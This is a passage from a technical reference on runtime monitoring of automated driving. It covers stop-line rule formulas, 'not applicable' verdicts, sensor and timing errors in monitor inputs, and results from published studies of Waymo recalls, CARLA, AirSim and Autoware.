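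In one 290-second motorway fragment, the monitor found many violations of the speed and following-distance rules, and fewer of the rules on overtaking and changing lanes. The speed rule applies at every moment on the main carriageway, whereas the overtaking rule applies only during an overtaking manoeuvre, so drivers have far fewer chances to break it. A fair comparison of how well drivers obey each rule would need to include how many times each rule applied.

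Many of the speed violations were also nuisance failures. The law sets a minimum speed for each lane, and Yu and colleagues explain that vehicles could hardly reach it in the congestion. In one example, a vehicle drove at 58 km/h in a lane with a minimum of 110 km/h. They suggest a later module that would cancel such violations based on the surrounding traffic. An engineer could instead put the condition "traffic allows this speed" in the trigger, so the verdict in a jam would be "not applicable".

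Some odd results came from an obligation that was too strict, rather than from the trigger. At the junction, the monitor reported many vehicles outside their "virtual lane", the ideal path across the junction, because Yu and colleagues had drawn these paths as exact arcs with no tolerance.

A trigger domain can give each time step its own status. The rule is inactive at steps where the trigger is false and active where it is true, and at each active step the car either keeps the rule or breaks it. This pointwise scheme suits the following-distance rule, which the monitor can judge from a single step, and it shows how much of a drive the rule governed. But it weights results by time, so twenty seconds of tailgating become 200 violations at ten observations a second. The stop-line rule needs episodes because a single step does not show whether a car will stop before the line.

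Assumption-based runtime verification, which Alessandro Cimatti, Chun Tian and Stefano Tonetta described in 2019, adds a verdict for when the monitor's assumptions fail. The engineer supplies a formula and a model of how the system can behave, and the monitor considers only the continuations that the model allows. It can output true, false, inconclusive or, if the trace contradicts the model, "out-of-model".

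A sensible assumption for the stop line is `G ¬(s ∧ c)`, since a car cannot stand behind the line and drive over it at once. If faulty data produce `{s, c}`, the four-state machine treats an approaching car as having stopped, while an assumption-based monitor outputs "out-of-model". That verdict differs from "not applicable", which applies only when the data are sound and no stop line came up.

An assumption can also create vacuous passes. If the map shows a route without stop lines, the engineer might assume `G ¬a`. Every remaining continuation then satisfies the stop-line rule, so the monitor outputs "true" before the car has moved. That verdict is correct, but the car has not been tested. Under the same assumption, the companion monitor for `F a` outputs "false", which shows that the rule is not applicable to any part of the trip, including the part not yet driven.

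### A rule that an officer suspends

Sometimes one rule suspends another. A police officer who directs traffic by hand overrides signs and lights, so the stop-line rule is not applicable to a car that the officer waves through. The officer's signals also create new duties.

In November 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, filed two recalls with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), one concerned junctions where police or other emergency staff control the traffic. It came after a collision in which a car had followed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily hid the officer. Waymo completed the software update on 6 November. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes cars that failed to stay stopped for hand signals,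 and reports that the recall appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles.

A monitor can make a similar mistake, whatever went wrong in Waymo's software. Let `h` mean that an officer is visibly signalling the car to stop, `g` that an officer signals it to go, and `m` that the car is moving. There are two obvious ways to write the rule:

- `G(h → ¬m)`: the car does not move while it can see the stop signal
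- `G(h → (¬m W g))`: after a stop signal, the car does not move until it gets a signal to go

Suppose a van hides the officer at the third step and the car moves off at the fourth, giving the trace `{h} {h} {} {m}`. The first formula holds because it makes the rule inactive when the officer disappears from view. The second fails at the fourth step because it keeps the duty in force until someone ends it. If the monitor also suspends the stop-line rule only while the officer is visible, that rule applies again from the third step, as though nobody were directing traffic.

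The second formula needs one more release condition, since an officer may leave without waving anybody on. An engineer could add "the officer has gone", but it would have to mean more than "the officer is not visible".

Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, asks what happens if the person who waves a car through a red light is not a police officer. A monitor that accepted the signal would report the red-light rule as not applicable even though the car had broken it. Logging a reason with every "not applicable" verdict helps reviewers decide which ones to check. A verdict logged as "suspended by an officer" deserves a check against the video, while one logged as "no stop line" rarely does.

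Exceptions should come from the law, not from the design of the driving system. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns Waymo cars that had stopped, or were stopping, for a school bus with flashing red lights and then drove on before the lights went off. The report's description of the defect mentions features designed to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. If an engineer had copied this behaviour into the monitor as an exception, the monitor would have reported "not applicable" for the cases that led to the recall.

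### When the trigger misses cases

The new verdict can hide failures. Someone who wants better results can narrow a rule's trigger to exclude difficult cases. Suppose the trigger for the stop-line rule requires a clearly visible solid line. Where the paint has worn off, the rule never starts, and a car that rolls past the Stop sign gets "not applicable". This can also happen by accident if the sensors miss the sign.

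Missed triggers can change the failure rate a lot. Suppose 55 of the 1,000 trips actually included a stop line, and the trigger missed 15 of them because of worn paint. If the car rolled through on 6 of those 15, it failed on 8 of 55 trips, or 14.5%, rather than the measured 5%. The missed trips are also unlikely to be random, since a driving system that relies on the same paint will probably have trouble at the same junctions.

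A monitor with only pass and fail verdicts has the same weakness, though, and to a worse degree. If `a` is never true, `G(a → (¬c W s))` holds, so the 15 missed trips would count as passes and be hard to find among hundreds of others. The not-applicable verdict keeps them separate so that somebody can inspect them.

A not-applicable verdict is useful only if somebody inspects it. The monitor cannot distinguish a trip without a stop line from a trip whose stop line it missed, so the check has to use other information. If the map shows stop lines on 55 trips and the monitor reports stop lines on only 40, 15 are unexplained. The trace can also reveal a missed stop line. In the four-state machine, `{c}` leaves the state `never` unchanged, but a car cannot cross a stop line without first approaching it. An engineer can therefore make the monitor raise an alarm when it reads `{c}` in `never`, provided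 that the program that detects crossings does not depend on the one that detects approaches.

Where possible, the trigger should also not depend on the driving system's own decisions. In the monitor by Yu and colleagues, the lane-change checks start only if the car has decided to change lanes. Their recordings did not include decisions, so they inferred a decision to change lanes whenever a vehicle moved sideways at more than 0.25 m/s. In a real car the monitor would read the decision from the planner, so a car that drifted over the line by mistake would never trigger the lane-change checks. The rule on lane lines would still catch the drift, but only after six seconds.

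Widening the trigger to be safe can also make the failure rate misleadingly low. If it also covered 400 trips on which the car met only green traffic lights and had no duty to stop, the same 2 failures would become 2 in 440, or 0.45%. The extra trips would dilute the result much as the motorway trips did. Engineers should therefore define the trigger and its exceptions before they see any results, and publish the number of times the trigger occurred next to the failure rate.

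## Feeding the monitor: sensors, maps and timing

The stop-line monitor reads only the truth values of `a`, `s` and `c`, so one wrong value can produce a wrong verdict even if the formula and the machine are correct. Another program computes these values from measurements, a step engineers call instrumentation. For each proposition, the engineer has to choose a source, a threshold and a sampling rate.

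### Where the truth values come from

| Source | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Exact positions and speeds of everything in the scene | Covers only simulated traffic |
| The car's own perception | Available on every drive; shows what the planner had to work with | Repeats the car's mistakes |
| Map | Includes stop lines that are worn or hidden | Omits temporary signs; requires an accurate position |
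| Messages on the vehicle network | Speed and brake data without changes to the car | Limited to what the car's components already send |
| Separate sensor | Its errors coincide less often with the car's | Costs money and needs calibration |

A monitor can combine data from several sources. For the stop-line rule, `a` might come from a map, `s` from the wheel speeds and `c` from an extra camera pointed at the road.

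*A Runtime Verification Framework for Autonomous Driving Systems* uses a simulator to test Autoware, an open-source driving system. A script defines the traffic, and a recorder writes the true paths of all vehicles and the system's internal decisions, such as its planned path, to a trace file. A separate program then checks the file offline against LTL formulas.

An engineer may have no access to a real car's driving software. In 2014 Aaron Kane, Thomas Fuhrman and Philip Koopman reported on an external monitor for an automotive development platform. They had little access to source code and used only messages already sent over the vehicle's network. The monitor still found violations of critical requirements, on a simulator with real vehicle hardware and in logs from a prototype car.

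The messages did not fully show what the system intended to do, so its intent had to be approximated. Warming up the monitor after the system changed mode was also difficult, because its stored values no longer described the current situation. A stop-line monitor has the same problem if it starts halfway through an approach. It has missed `a`, so it outputs "not applicable" even if the car rolls through. It should therefore give no verdict on an approach whose beginning it did not record.

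Daian, Manja and colleagues (2016) put such checks in an in-vehicle control unit that compares network messages with safety rules and can also recover from violations. A certifying compiler translates the rules into a program and produces a proof along with it. The proof covers only the code, so a wrong speed message can still lead to a wrong verdict.

### How one wrong value changes the verdict

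| Error | What the car did | Trace the monitor reads | Correct verdict | Reported verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed stop line | Rolled through | `{} {} {} {}` | Fail | Not applicable |
| Phantom stop line | Drove along an open road | `{} {a} {} {c}` | Not applicable | Fail |
| Speed wrongly read as zero | Rolled through | `{} {a} {s} {c}` | Fail | Pass |
| Standstill not detected | Stopped, then crossed | `{} {a} {} {c}` | Pass | Fail |
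| Missed crossing | Rolled through | `{} {a} {} {}` | Fail | Pending |

A phantom stop line might come from a Stop sign that faces a side road. A missed crossing can leave the obligation to stop open until the vehicle stops properly at the next line, so the log shows one pass instead of a fail and a pass.

The speed error can come from the sensor's resolution, and a threshold finer than the sensor can measure makes the check look more precise than it is. If a wheel sensor gives 48 pulses per turn and the wheel's circumference is two metres, the car travels about 4 cm between pulses. At 0.05 m/s, that takes 0.8 seconds, so a program that reports a standstill after half a second without a pulse would wrongly pass a car that is still moving. With the limit of 0.01 m/s that Maierhofer and colleagues use, the program would have to wait about four seconds to confirm a standstill.

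Small error rates matter most when the car drives well. Suppose a car makes 1,000 approaches and rolls through on 10 of them. If the monitor misses the standstill in 2% of the 990 proper stops, it reports about 20 false fails along with the 10 real ones, so about two thirds of its reported failures are false.

### When the monitor shares the car's perception

Suppose a car's perception misses 20 stop lines in 1,000 approaches, and the car rolls through those 20 but stops correctly at the others. A monitor that uses the same perception reports 980 passes, 20 "not applicable" verdicts and no failures.

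A separate sensor that also misses 2% of lines, but whose errors are independent of the car's, would catch 19 or 20 of the failures. But low sun or worn paint may affect both sensors. If the separate sensor misses half of the lines that the car misses, it would catch only 10. The monitor should therefore use a different kind of source, such as a map, rather than a second camera of the same type.

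A monitor on the car's own perception is still useful for checking whether the planner obeys the rule given what it was told. Running the same monitor on an independent trace as well helps to locate a fault:

| Verdict on the independent trace | Verdict on the car's perception | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fail | Fail | The planner or the controls failed to stop the car |
| Fail | Not applicable | Perception missed the line |
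| Not applicable | Pass | The car stopped for a line that does not exist |

The simulated Autoware traces allow this comparison because they contain both the true paths and the system's decisions.

### Sampling rate and short events

A monitor samples the car at fixed moments, so an event that begins and ends between two samples leaves no mark in the trace. Suppose a car enters a four-metre approach zone at 3 m/s, brakes evenly and stands still for 0.6 seconds, one metre behind the line. It then drives on. Rule 171 sets no minimum duration, so this is a proper stop. A monitor that samples once a second reads the following:

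| Time | What the car is doing | Speed | Set read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Approaching the zone | 3.0 m/s | `{}` |
| 1 s | Braking in the zone | 1.8 m/s | `{a}` |
| 2 s | About to stop | 0.3 m/s | `{}` |
| 3 s | Moving off | 0.4 m/s | `{}` |
| 4 s | Crossing the line | 2.4 m/s | `{c}` |

The car stood still from 2.2 to 2.8 seconds, but no sample falls in that period, so the monitor outputs a false fail. With one sample a second and a random starting time, the monitor misses 40% of such stops. At ten samples a second, the same stop gives six or seven sets containing `s`. To catch every stop of a given length, the interval between samples must be no longer than the stop, or no longer than half the stop if one message may get lost.

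Coarse sampling can also hide a clear violation. A car at 50 km/h crosses the four-metre zone in 0.29 seconds. With one sample a second, there is a 71% chance that no sample falls in the zone. The monitor then never reads `a` and reports "not applicable" for a car that ignored the line at full speed.

An engineer can have a small program watch the raw speed signal instead of running the whole monitor faster. The program sets `s` to true if the car has stood still behind the line at any time since the last step. A single step can then contain both the stop and the crossing, which gives `{s, c}`. The stop-line formula correctly passes this car, but the stricter obligation `¬c W (s ∧ ¬c)` would fail it, and a monitor that assumes `G ¬(s ∧ c)` would output "out-of-model". The engineer therefore has to choose the formula and the sampling method together.

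### Messages that arrive at different times

Sensor data reaches the monitor with different delays. A speed message may arrive within milliseconds, while a camera image first has to go through a neural network. If the monitor uses the latest value from each source, it can combine an old position with a new speed.

Delays can also reverse the order of events. A car that halts briefly with its nose at the line may cross it half a second later. If its speed messages arrive a second after its position messages, the monitor reads `{c}` before `{s}` and fails the car. Out-of-date position data can cause the opposite error, because a car that stops just past the line may seem to be standing behind it.

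To process measurements in the order they were taken, the system should timestamp each one when the sensor takes it, wait for the slowest source and then sort the data by timestamp. The wait delays every verdict, which hardly matters offline but can matter if the monitor triggers a reaction in the car. The engineer also has to set a maximum age for each value. If the speed sensor has sent no data for two seconds, the monitor should treat the speed as unknown rather than reuse the last reading.

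### Monitoring with missing information

Standard monitors treat any proposition missing from the trace as false, which can cause wrong verdicts when a sensor has delivered no data. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (Ferrando and Malvone, 2024) gives the example of a rover that inspects barrels of nuclear waste and must not abort its mission unless it detects gamma radiation. The rover aborts because of gamma radiation, but its sensor cannot distinguish the types of radiation, so the trace contains only the decision to abort. A standard monitor therefore reports a violation.

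Ferrando and Malvone replace each proposition with two, one for "true" and one for "false". If neither is present, the value is unknown. If a sensor cannot distinguish two propositions, the monitor gets a value for them only when both are true or both are false. For example, a blurred camera may not be able to distinguish a Stop sign from another red sign. If `a` means "there is a Stop sign", then `a` is false when there is no red sign and unknown when there is one.

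With unknown values, a trace may satisfy neither a formula nor its negation. Ferrando and Malvone therefore add a third automaton to the two in the usual construction, for traces that leave the formula undefined. The monitor has six verdicts, depending on which outcomes are still possible:

| Outcomes still possible | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Satisfied | True |
| Violated | False |
| Undefined | Undefined |
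| Satisfied, undefined | Unknown, but never false |
| Violated, undefined | Unknown, but never true |
| All three | Unknown |

If the speed data drop out for part of an approach and the car then crosses the line, a monitor for that episode outputs "undefined" rather than "pending", because more driving could not settle whether the car obeyed the rule there. The monitor for the whole rule outputs "unknown, but never true", because the car could still break the rule at a later line.

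Ferrando and Malvone prove that whenever their monitor outputs true or false, a monitor with complete information would give the same verdict. The proof assumes that the available values are correct, so a phantom stop line that perception reports with certainty still leads to a false fail verdict.

Another method is to follow every trace that could have occurred during a gap, as *Runtime Verification for Timed Event Streams with Partial Information* does. This applies a principle stated in the lecture notes *Runtime Verification*, that a monitor may output true or false only if that verdict holds for every run compatible with the observations.

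The four-state stop-line machine can do this by storing a set of possible states. After `{a}`, it is in `open`. If the speed is missing at the next step, the possible states are `open` and `obeyed`. A crossing changes these to `failed` and `obeyed`, so the verdict is unknown. If the monitor reads `{s}` instead, both states lead to `obeyed`, so the gap does not affect the verdict. An engineer should therefore not discard a whole drive because of one gap.

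The machine's current state also determines which data it needs: `a` on open road, and only `s` and `c` during an approach. Ferrando and Malvone develop a similar idea for monitors that cannot use every sensor at full quality. They assign a cost and an expected benefit to each improvement in sensing, then choose the best combination within a budget.

In one example, the monitor has a budget of 3 units. Distinguishing a cut in a barrel from rust uses 2 units, and identifying the type of radiation uses 3. A monitor that chooses once cannot do both, so it cannot settle a rule that depends on both. A monitor that chooses again every two steps identifies the radiation first, then distinguishes the cut from rust, and correctly outputs false. It would have missed the violation in the opposite order. It chose the right order only because of a tie-breaking rule, since both options had the same expected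 benefit.

### Monitoring with wrong information

Missing data are easier to handle than wrong data because the monitor can at least detect a gap. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* covers both. It mentions messages from a Mars rover that arrived out of order, and lost data from drones that caused false readings and forced engineers to tune their monitors by hand. The framework distinguishes four kinds of error. This is how each can affect a proper stop, `{a} {s} {c}`:

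| Error | Trace the monitor reads | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated set | `{a} {s} {s} {c}` | Pass |
| Lost set | `{a} {c}` | Fail |
| Two neighbouring sets swapped | `{a} {c} {s}` | Fail |
| Corrupted set | `{a} {} {c}` | Fail |

A formula is immune to a kind of error if the error never changes the LTL3 verdict. Every LTL formula without the operator X is immune to repetition, including the stop-line rule, but the stop-line rule is not immune to any of the other errors. An engineer can therefore sample a slow sensor quickly without changing the verdict, but has to protect the monitor against the other errors.

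For corrupted sets, the framework gives an exact rule. If at most *l* sets are corrupt and the monitor reads a proposition at least *k* + *l* times, the proposition was really true at least *k* times. No less demanding test gives this guarantee. Conversely, fewer than *k* readings guarantee that the proposition was true fewer than *k* + *l* times. Suppose at most one set per approach is corrupt and the monitor samples ten times a second. The readings of `s` before the crossing then mean the following:

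- Two or more: the car stood still.
- One: unknown.
- None: the car did not stand still for 0.2 seconds or longer.

Existing tools can check such counts because LTL can express "at least *n* times". However, the guarantee holds only if errors stay within the assumed limit, and fog or a dirty lens can exceed that limit by corrupting dozens of consecutive sets.

Two imperfect networks can also correct each other's errors. Suppose one may swap one pair of neighbouring messages and the other may corrupt one message. If both deliver `{a} {s} {c}`, the approach (`a`) and the stop (`s`) happened in that order. If the first network had swapped either of them, two of the three sets would be wrong, but the second network can corrupt only one. The crossing (`c`) remains uncertain because the first network may have swapped it with the next message.

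Some sensor faults become visible only some time after they occur. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* call a system diagnosable if every fault eventually leads to observations that a fault-free run could not produce. A camera that freezes while the car waits in a queue sends the same image as a working one. The fault becomes visible once the car moves, but the wait could be any length. The monitor may have used false data in the meantime, so engineers should also check its verdicts from before the alarm.

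### Monitoring perception itself

Another approach is to check the car's perception directly. Castelino, Rothemann and colleagues, in *Connected Vehicle Perception Monitoring*, propose to compare it with what other vehicles and roadside sensors detect. These already have a standard format for exchanging lists of detected objects, and pedestrians and cyclists can send their positions from a phone. The monitor would work in four steps:

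1. Collect the messages from everyone who can see the same stretch of road.
2. Work out which detections belong to the same object.
3. Merge them into one common model of the scene.
4. Compare each car's detections with the model, and switch a car to a fallback system if it has missed an object or reported one that does not exist.

The vehicles have different designs, so they are less likely to make the same mistake. The concept has no test results yet, but Castelino and colleagues plan to try it in a simulator by removing objects from a car's perception and checking whether the monitor reacts. It deals with road users, so it would help more with the safe-gap clause than with finding the stop line.

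Castelino and colleagues discuss several unsolved problems, including where to run the monitor. A monitor outside the car is independent of the car's computers, but it can check only what the car transmits and may react too slowly. A monitor inside the car has access to more data but competes with the driving system for computing power. They therefore suggest running simple health checks inside the car and perception comparisons outside it.

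Vehicles can synchronise their clocks by satellite, but they still measure, process and send data at different moments, so the monitor has to predict where each object is now. A poor prediction can make one pedestrian look like two. Excluding late messages improves the model, but may remove the only report of a hidden pedestrian. Each message also includes the sender's confidence that an object exists and in its type, along with the accuracy of the measurements. These figures help only if the sender estimates them well, including in bad weather.

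### A checklist for the stop-line monitor

The log should contain:

- the raw measurement behind each proposition, with its source
- the time of each measurement and the time it arrived
- every gap in the data, marked as unknown rather than false
- the stop lines that the car detected and those from an independent source
- the versions of the map, the formula and all thresholds

The engineer should justify each threshold in both directions:

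| Threshold | If too low | If too high |
|---|---|---|
| Standstill speed | Sensor noise fails proper stops | Rolling cars pass |
| Length of the approach zone | Fast cars cross it between samples | Cars that stop further back in a queue pass |
| Interval between samples | More data and computation | Brief stops disappear |
| Maximum age of a value | Too many unknown verdicts | Old values count as current |
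| Confidence required to report a stop line | Phantom lines cause false fails | Missed lines count as "not applicable" |

Finally, the engineer should test the monitor with seeded faults, which are errors added on purpose. Kane, Fuhrman and Koopman also found that feeding faulty inputs to the system was a useful way to exercise their monitor. For the stop line, these tests have clear expected results:

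| Seeded fault | Expected result |
|---|---|
| A simulated car never stops at stop lines | Fail at every line |
| Remove `a` from a drive that rolls through | Alarm because the map shows a stop line |
| Add one false `s` to a drive that rolls through | Unknown, not pass |
| Remove the speed data during an approach | Unknown, not pass or fail |
| Deliver the messages of a proper stop in the wrong order | Pass, after sorting by timestamp |
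| Repeat every set | No change |

The number of tests limits what they can show. If the monitor catches all of 60 seeded violations, its miss rate is below about 5% with 95% confidence, provided the seeded violations resemble real ones.

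## What monitored driving systems have shown

Researchers have run monitors on planned manoeuvres, simulated cars, model cars and full-size cars. The monitors found real faults, including a software bug that nobody had noticed. However, none of the monitors below outputs "not applicable" as a separate verdict, so some of their passes may be vacuous.

### Early monitors: planned manoeuvres and cruise control

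Esterle, Aravantinos and Knoll (2019), in *From Specifications to Behavior*, checked manoeuvres before the car carried them out. Their planner lists the manoeuvres the car could make over the next four seconds. Each manoeuvre is a trace that records whether the car would be in front of, behind, left of or right of each road user, and whether it would be on a pedestrian crossing.

Researchers wrote three rules of the Vienna Convention in LTL: no overtaking on the right outside congestion, no overtaking a vehicle at a pedestrian crossing, and no driving in front of a pedestrian on a crossing. A standard model checker, NuSMV, then returned true or false for each trace.

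In a scenario with a pedestrian crossing, the planner found 139 manoeuvres at one-second steps, and the rules excluded 56 of them (40%). Each check took about 22 milliseconds per road user. With half-second steps there were 75,441 manoeuvres, and checking them one by one would take half an hour.

A plan that never overtakes satisfies both overtaking rules. This hardly matters for a planner, which only needs to know which plans are lawful. The short traces are a bigger problem. The rule against passing on the right applies only if the car starts behind the other vehicle, so a car can move to the right lane under one plan and pass under the next without either plan breaking the rule. Esterle and colleagues suggest adding past steps to the trace.

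*Runtime Verification of Autonomous Driving Systems in CARLA* (Zapridou, Bartocci and Katsaros, 2020) describes online monitoring of an adaptive cruise control in CARLA, an urban driving simulator. The monitor used signal temporal logic, which gives a margin as well as a verdict, to check that the car stayed further from the vehicle ahead than a calculated safe distance. The car broke this rule with two controller settings, so a plain "fail" would not have distinguished them. With one setting, it broke the rule for over 15 seconds (more than 300 steps of 0.05 seconds) while it waited at a red light. With the other, it broke the rule only slightly and soon recovered.

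The graph for the first setting has gaps where the vehicle ahead was too far away and the cruise control was off. These gaps are an early form of "not applicable", although the monitor does not label them that way. The simulator paused while the monitor calculated, so the experiment does not show whether the monitor would be fast enough in a real car.

### A traffic-light monitor and the dilemma zone

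Aniculaesei and Elhajji (2025), in *Runtime Monitoring Approach to Safeguard Behavior of Autonomous Vehicles at Traffic Lights*, built an online monitor for the moment when a light turns amber. Under the Vienna rules, a car may not pass the stop line on amber unless it can no longer stop safely. Two distances from the line determine what the car can do:

- X_C: the shortest distance in which it can stop safely
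- X_0: the greatest distance from which it can clear the junction before the light turns red

If X_0 is smaller than X_C, a car between the two distances is in the dilemma zone, too close to stop gently and too far away to clear the junction in time. If X_0 is larger, a car between them can do either.

Aniculaesei and Elhajji name the factors behind these distances but give no values. For a car that keeps its speed until it brakes, simple mechanics gives:

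`X_C = v·t + v²/(2b)`

`X_0 = v·T − w`

Here v is the speed, t the reaction time, b the braking rate, T the length of the amber phase, and w the distance from the line to the far side of the junction plus the length of the car. The table assumes a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, gentle braking at 2.9 m/s² (the lowest rate in the safe-distance formula of Zapridou and colleagues), three seconds of amber and a w of 20 metres.

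| Speed | X_C | X_0 | Dilemma zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 16 m | 5 m | 5 to 16 m from the line |
| 50 km/h | 40 m | 22 m | 22 to 40 m |
| 70 km/h | 75 m | 38 m | 38 to 75 m |

Suppose a car at 50 km/h is 30 metres from the stop line when the light turns amber. If it drives on, it covers 42 metres in three seconds but needs 50 metres to clear the junction. If it brakes gently, it stops 10 metres past the line. To stop at the line, it has to brake at about 4.2 m/s², which is hard but possible.

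The monitor has three LTL rules, each of the form `G(situation → X response)`:

| Situation | Response at the next step |
|---|---|
| The light is red or amber and the distance equals X_C | Brake gently |
| The light turns from green to amber in the dilemma zone | Brake hard |
| The light turns from green to amber at a distance of X_0 or less | Drive on |

The rule for the dilemma zone is stricter than the law. At 30 km/h, a car six metres from the line can't stop before it even when braking at 9.8 m/s², because it needs 7.7 metres. The Vienna rules let this car pass, but the formula requires it to brake hard, and it would stop across the line. The size of the zone depends on the definition of X_0. If the car only has to reach the line before red, w is zero, and under the same assumptions the zone disappears at 30 and 50 km/h.

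At 50 km/h and ten steps a second, the car moves 1.4 metres per step, so its distance will almost never equal X_C exactly, and nearly every drive would satisfy the first rule's formula vacuously. To avoid this, the program tests whether the distance is at least X_C, with a tolerance, so it checks a different rule from the formula.

Aniculaesei and Elhajji translated the formulas into code by hand. In their published code for the dilemma zone, a flag becomes true when the car is in the zone, but emergency braking starts when the flag is false. On its own, this code would brake cars outside the zone. Other parts of the program may correct this, but using a tool to generate the monitor from the formula avoids the risk of such a mismatch.

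The monitor was tested in the AirSim simulator, with 100 runs at target speeds of 30, 50 and 70 km/h. It took 40 to 65 milliseconds to react, during which a car at 13 m/s travels less than a metre. This is below the 100 milliseconds assumed to be the limit for safe driving. A delay of more than 50 milliseconds could still violate the formulas, because the X ("next") operator allows only one step, which lasts 50 milliseconds at 20 steps a second.

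None of the 100 runs ended in a violation. If each run was an independent test, this would put the violation rate below about 3% with 95% confidence. But Aniculaesei and Elhajji describe the runs as approaches to a red light on a straight road, and they do not report how often the light turned amber while the car was in the dilemma zone. Few or none of the runs may therefore have tested the rule that motivated the monitor. The only verdicts are "valid" and "invalid", so the results do not distinguish runs that obeyed the rule from runs in which it never applied.

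The monitor also intervenes by switching the car to gentle or emergency braking, which makes it similar to runtime enforcement systems such as *REDriver* (2024). A run without violations therefore reflects the behaviour of the car and the monitor together. The car had no automated driving system, so Aniculaesei and Elhajji imitated one with manual control.

In another 27 runs, the distance to the light ranged from 1 to 85 metres. The monitor detected the relevant light every time up to 76 metres and never beyond that. Under the assumptions above, a car at 70 km/h must start braking 75 metres from the light to brake gently, so it would have a margin of about one metre.

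At close range, the monitor wrongly treated lights for other lanes or directions as applying to the car. It did this with one or two lights at 20 to 25 metres and three or four below 10 metres. At 30 km/h the whole dilemma zone lies within this range. If a neighbouring light turned amber while the car was in that zone, the monitor could make the car brake hard even though its own light was green.

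### A bug in recordings of model cars

In *Post-hoc Scenario-based Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, Schallau, Schmid and colleagues analysed driving data offline. Three one-tenth-scale model cars drove 30 laps of an oval track in a platoon, broadcasting their position and speed by radio. A motion-capture system measured their true positions, so the data are far more accurate than data from a car on the road.

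Schallau and colleagues split the eight-minute recording into phases of acceleration and braking, which gave 673 segments for the second car and 622 for the third. They labelled each segment with its situation, such as "entering the tight curve, at high speed, close to the car in front". Monitors written in an extension of LTL that can also compare values at different times checked whether the cars followed the rules. Some rules concerned driving, such as never braking harder than 3 m/s², and others the radio messages.

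The braking rule failed 64 times, mostly in the tight curve or just before it. The labels helped trace these failures to the cars entering the curve too fast, taking it too wide and braking hard to stay on the track. Three times, the third car then fell so far behind that it lost its connection to the car in front. The followers copied the path of the car ahead instead of adjusting to the curve themselves.

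Monitoring also revealed a previously unknown bug. A car has to send a new message whenever its speed has changed by more than 0.05 m/s since the last one. The monitor reported 126 failures, which Schallau and colleagues traced to a missing absolute value in the controller. The program compared the signed change in speed with the threshold, so only increases triggered a message. As a result, a car did not inform the one behind it when it braked, which is when the message matters most.

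The monitor for changes of direction appears to contain the same mistake. Its printed formula also uses a signed difference, so it counts a ten-degree turn one way as a change but not the same turn the other way. The monitor would then pass a car that failed to report a turn in the uncounted direction. Counting how often each trigger occurred, separately for left and right turns, would reveal the mistake.

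The only verdicts are "pass" and "fail", and a message followed by no change in speed counts as a pass. The labels could make up for the missing "not applicable" verdict, since they show which situation each segment contains. Every lap includes every curve, so the cars had the same number of chances to fail in each, which makes the cluster of failures in the tight curve meaningful.

### Stop signs and other rules in CARLA

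A scene graph describes a traffic scene as a network. Its nodes are cars, lanes, signs and lights, and its links are relations such as "is in" or "controls". A monitor can derive its propositions from this network. For example, `hasStop` is true if the car is in a lane that a stop sign controls.

Researchers used scene graphs to monitor Interfuser, TCP and LAV, the three top-ranked systems in CARLA's public driving competition in June 2022. They took nine rules from the Virginia traffic code and wrote them in LTL for finite traces. Some rules needed a threshold that the code does not give, so the researchers tried three values for each of those rules, for a total of 15 monitors. Each system drove ten routes, and the monitors checked it twice per second of simulated time. The monitors received the true scene from the simulator, so sensor errors did not affect the results.

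Out of 150 possible violations per system, Interfuser committed 72, LAV 65 and TCP 51. Each monitor stops at its first violation on a route, so these figures count the route-monitor pairs with a violation, and a car that broke a rule once on a route counts the same as one that broke it throughout.

One of the rules is close to the worked example of this reference:

`G((¬hasStop ∧ X hasStop) → X(hasStop U (isStopped ∨ G hasStop)))`

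The formula requires that once a stop sign starts to control the car's lane, it keeps doing so until the car stops. The part after the second X is the same as `hasStop W isStopped`, so a trip that ends during the approach does not fail. The formula does not require the car to stop at the line, and one stop is enough for two consecutive signs along the same lane. A car that leaves the lane before the line, for instance into a driveway, would fail.

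The three systems broke this rule on 22 of 30 routes. That is a poor result, but it is a rate per route, not per stop sign, and at two observations a second, some of the recorded violations may have been brief stops that fell between samples.

No system broke the rule against driving fast within four metres of another vehicle, at any of three speed limits. The researchers concluded that the cars kept their distance. They are probably right, since a careful car never comes that close, but any passes on an empty road would be vacuous, because there was no other vehicle to keep away from.

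Another rule forbids stopping without a reason. Its monitors reported violations on 17 routes, and the researchers examined each one. In nine cases, the car had no good reason to stop. In four, it had stopped behind a vehicle that was beyond the formula's seven-metre limit, and in another four, a traffic light was just changing from red. Nearly half of the reported violations were therefore nuisance failures caused by the way the formula defined a reason to stop.

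The threshold could also determine the result. TCP had violations on eight routes when the time allowed to leave a junction was five seconds, and none when it was ten.

### Avoidable collisions in Autoware

*A Runtime Verification Framework for Autonomous Driving Systems* describes a recorder that can write a simulated Autoware drive as a small state machine in the language Maude. Maude's model checker then tests the LTL formulas on that state machine, so the researchers didn't have to write a search algorithm.

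Researchers at JAIST tested the self-driving system Autoware in three situations from a Japanese car industry safety standard: a vehicle cuts in, a vehicle ahead swerves away from an obstacle, and a vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. According to the institute's press release, *New Verification Framework Uncovers Safety Lapses in Self-Driving System Autoware* (2025), Autoware did not consistently avoid collisions that a careful human driver would avoid. The standard includes a model of this driver. A collision that the model could not avoid either would not count against the system, so the model works like a condition in the premise of a rule.

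*Autoware Safety Analysis in cutin, cutout, and deceleration scenarios* gives an example in which Autoware, driving at 30 km/h, collided with a car that cut in from the next lane. The other car was travelling at 10 km/h and cut in 11 metres ahead, moving sideways at 1.6 m/s. The gap was closing at 20 km/h, which left Autoware two seconds to avoid a collision. If it had reacted within half a second, braking at about 1.9 m/s² would have been enough, which is gentler than many everyday stops.

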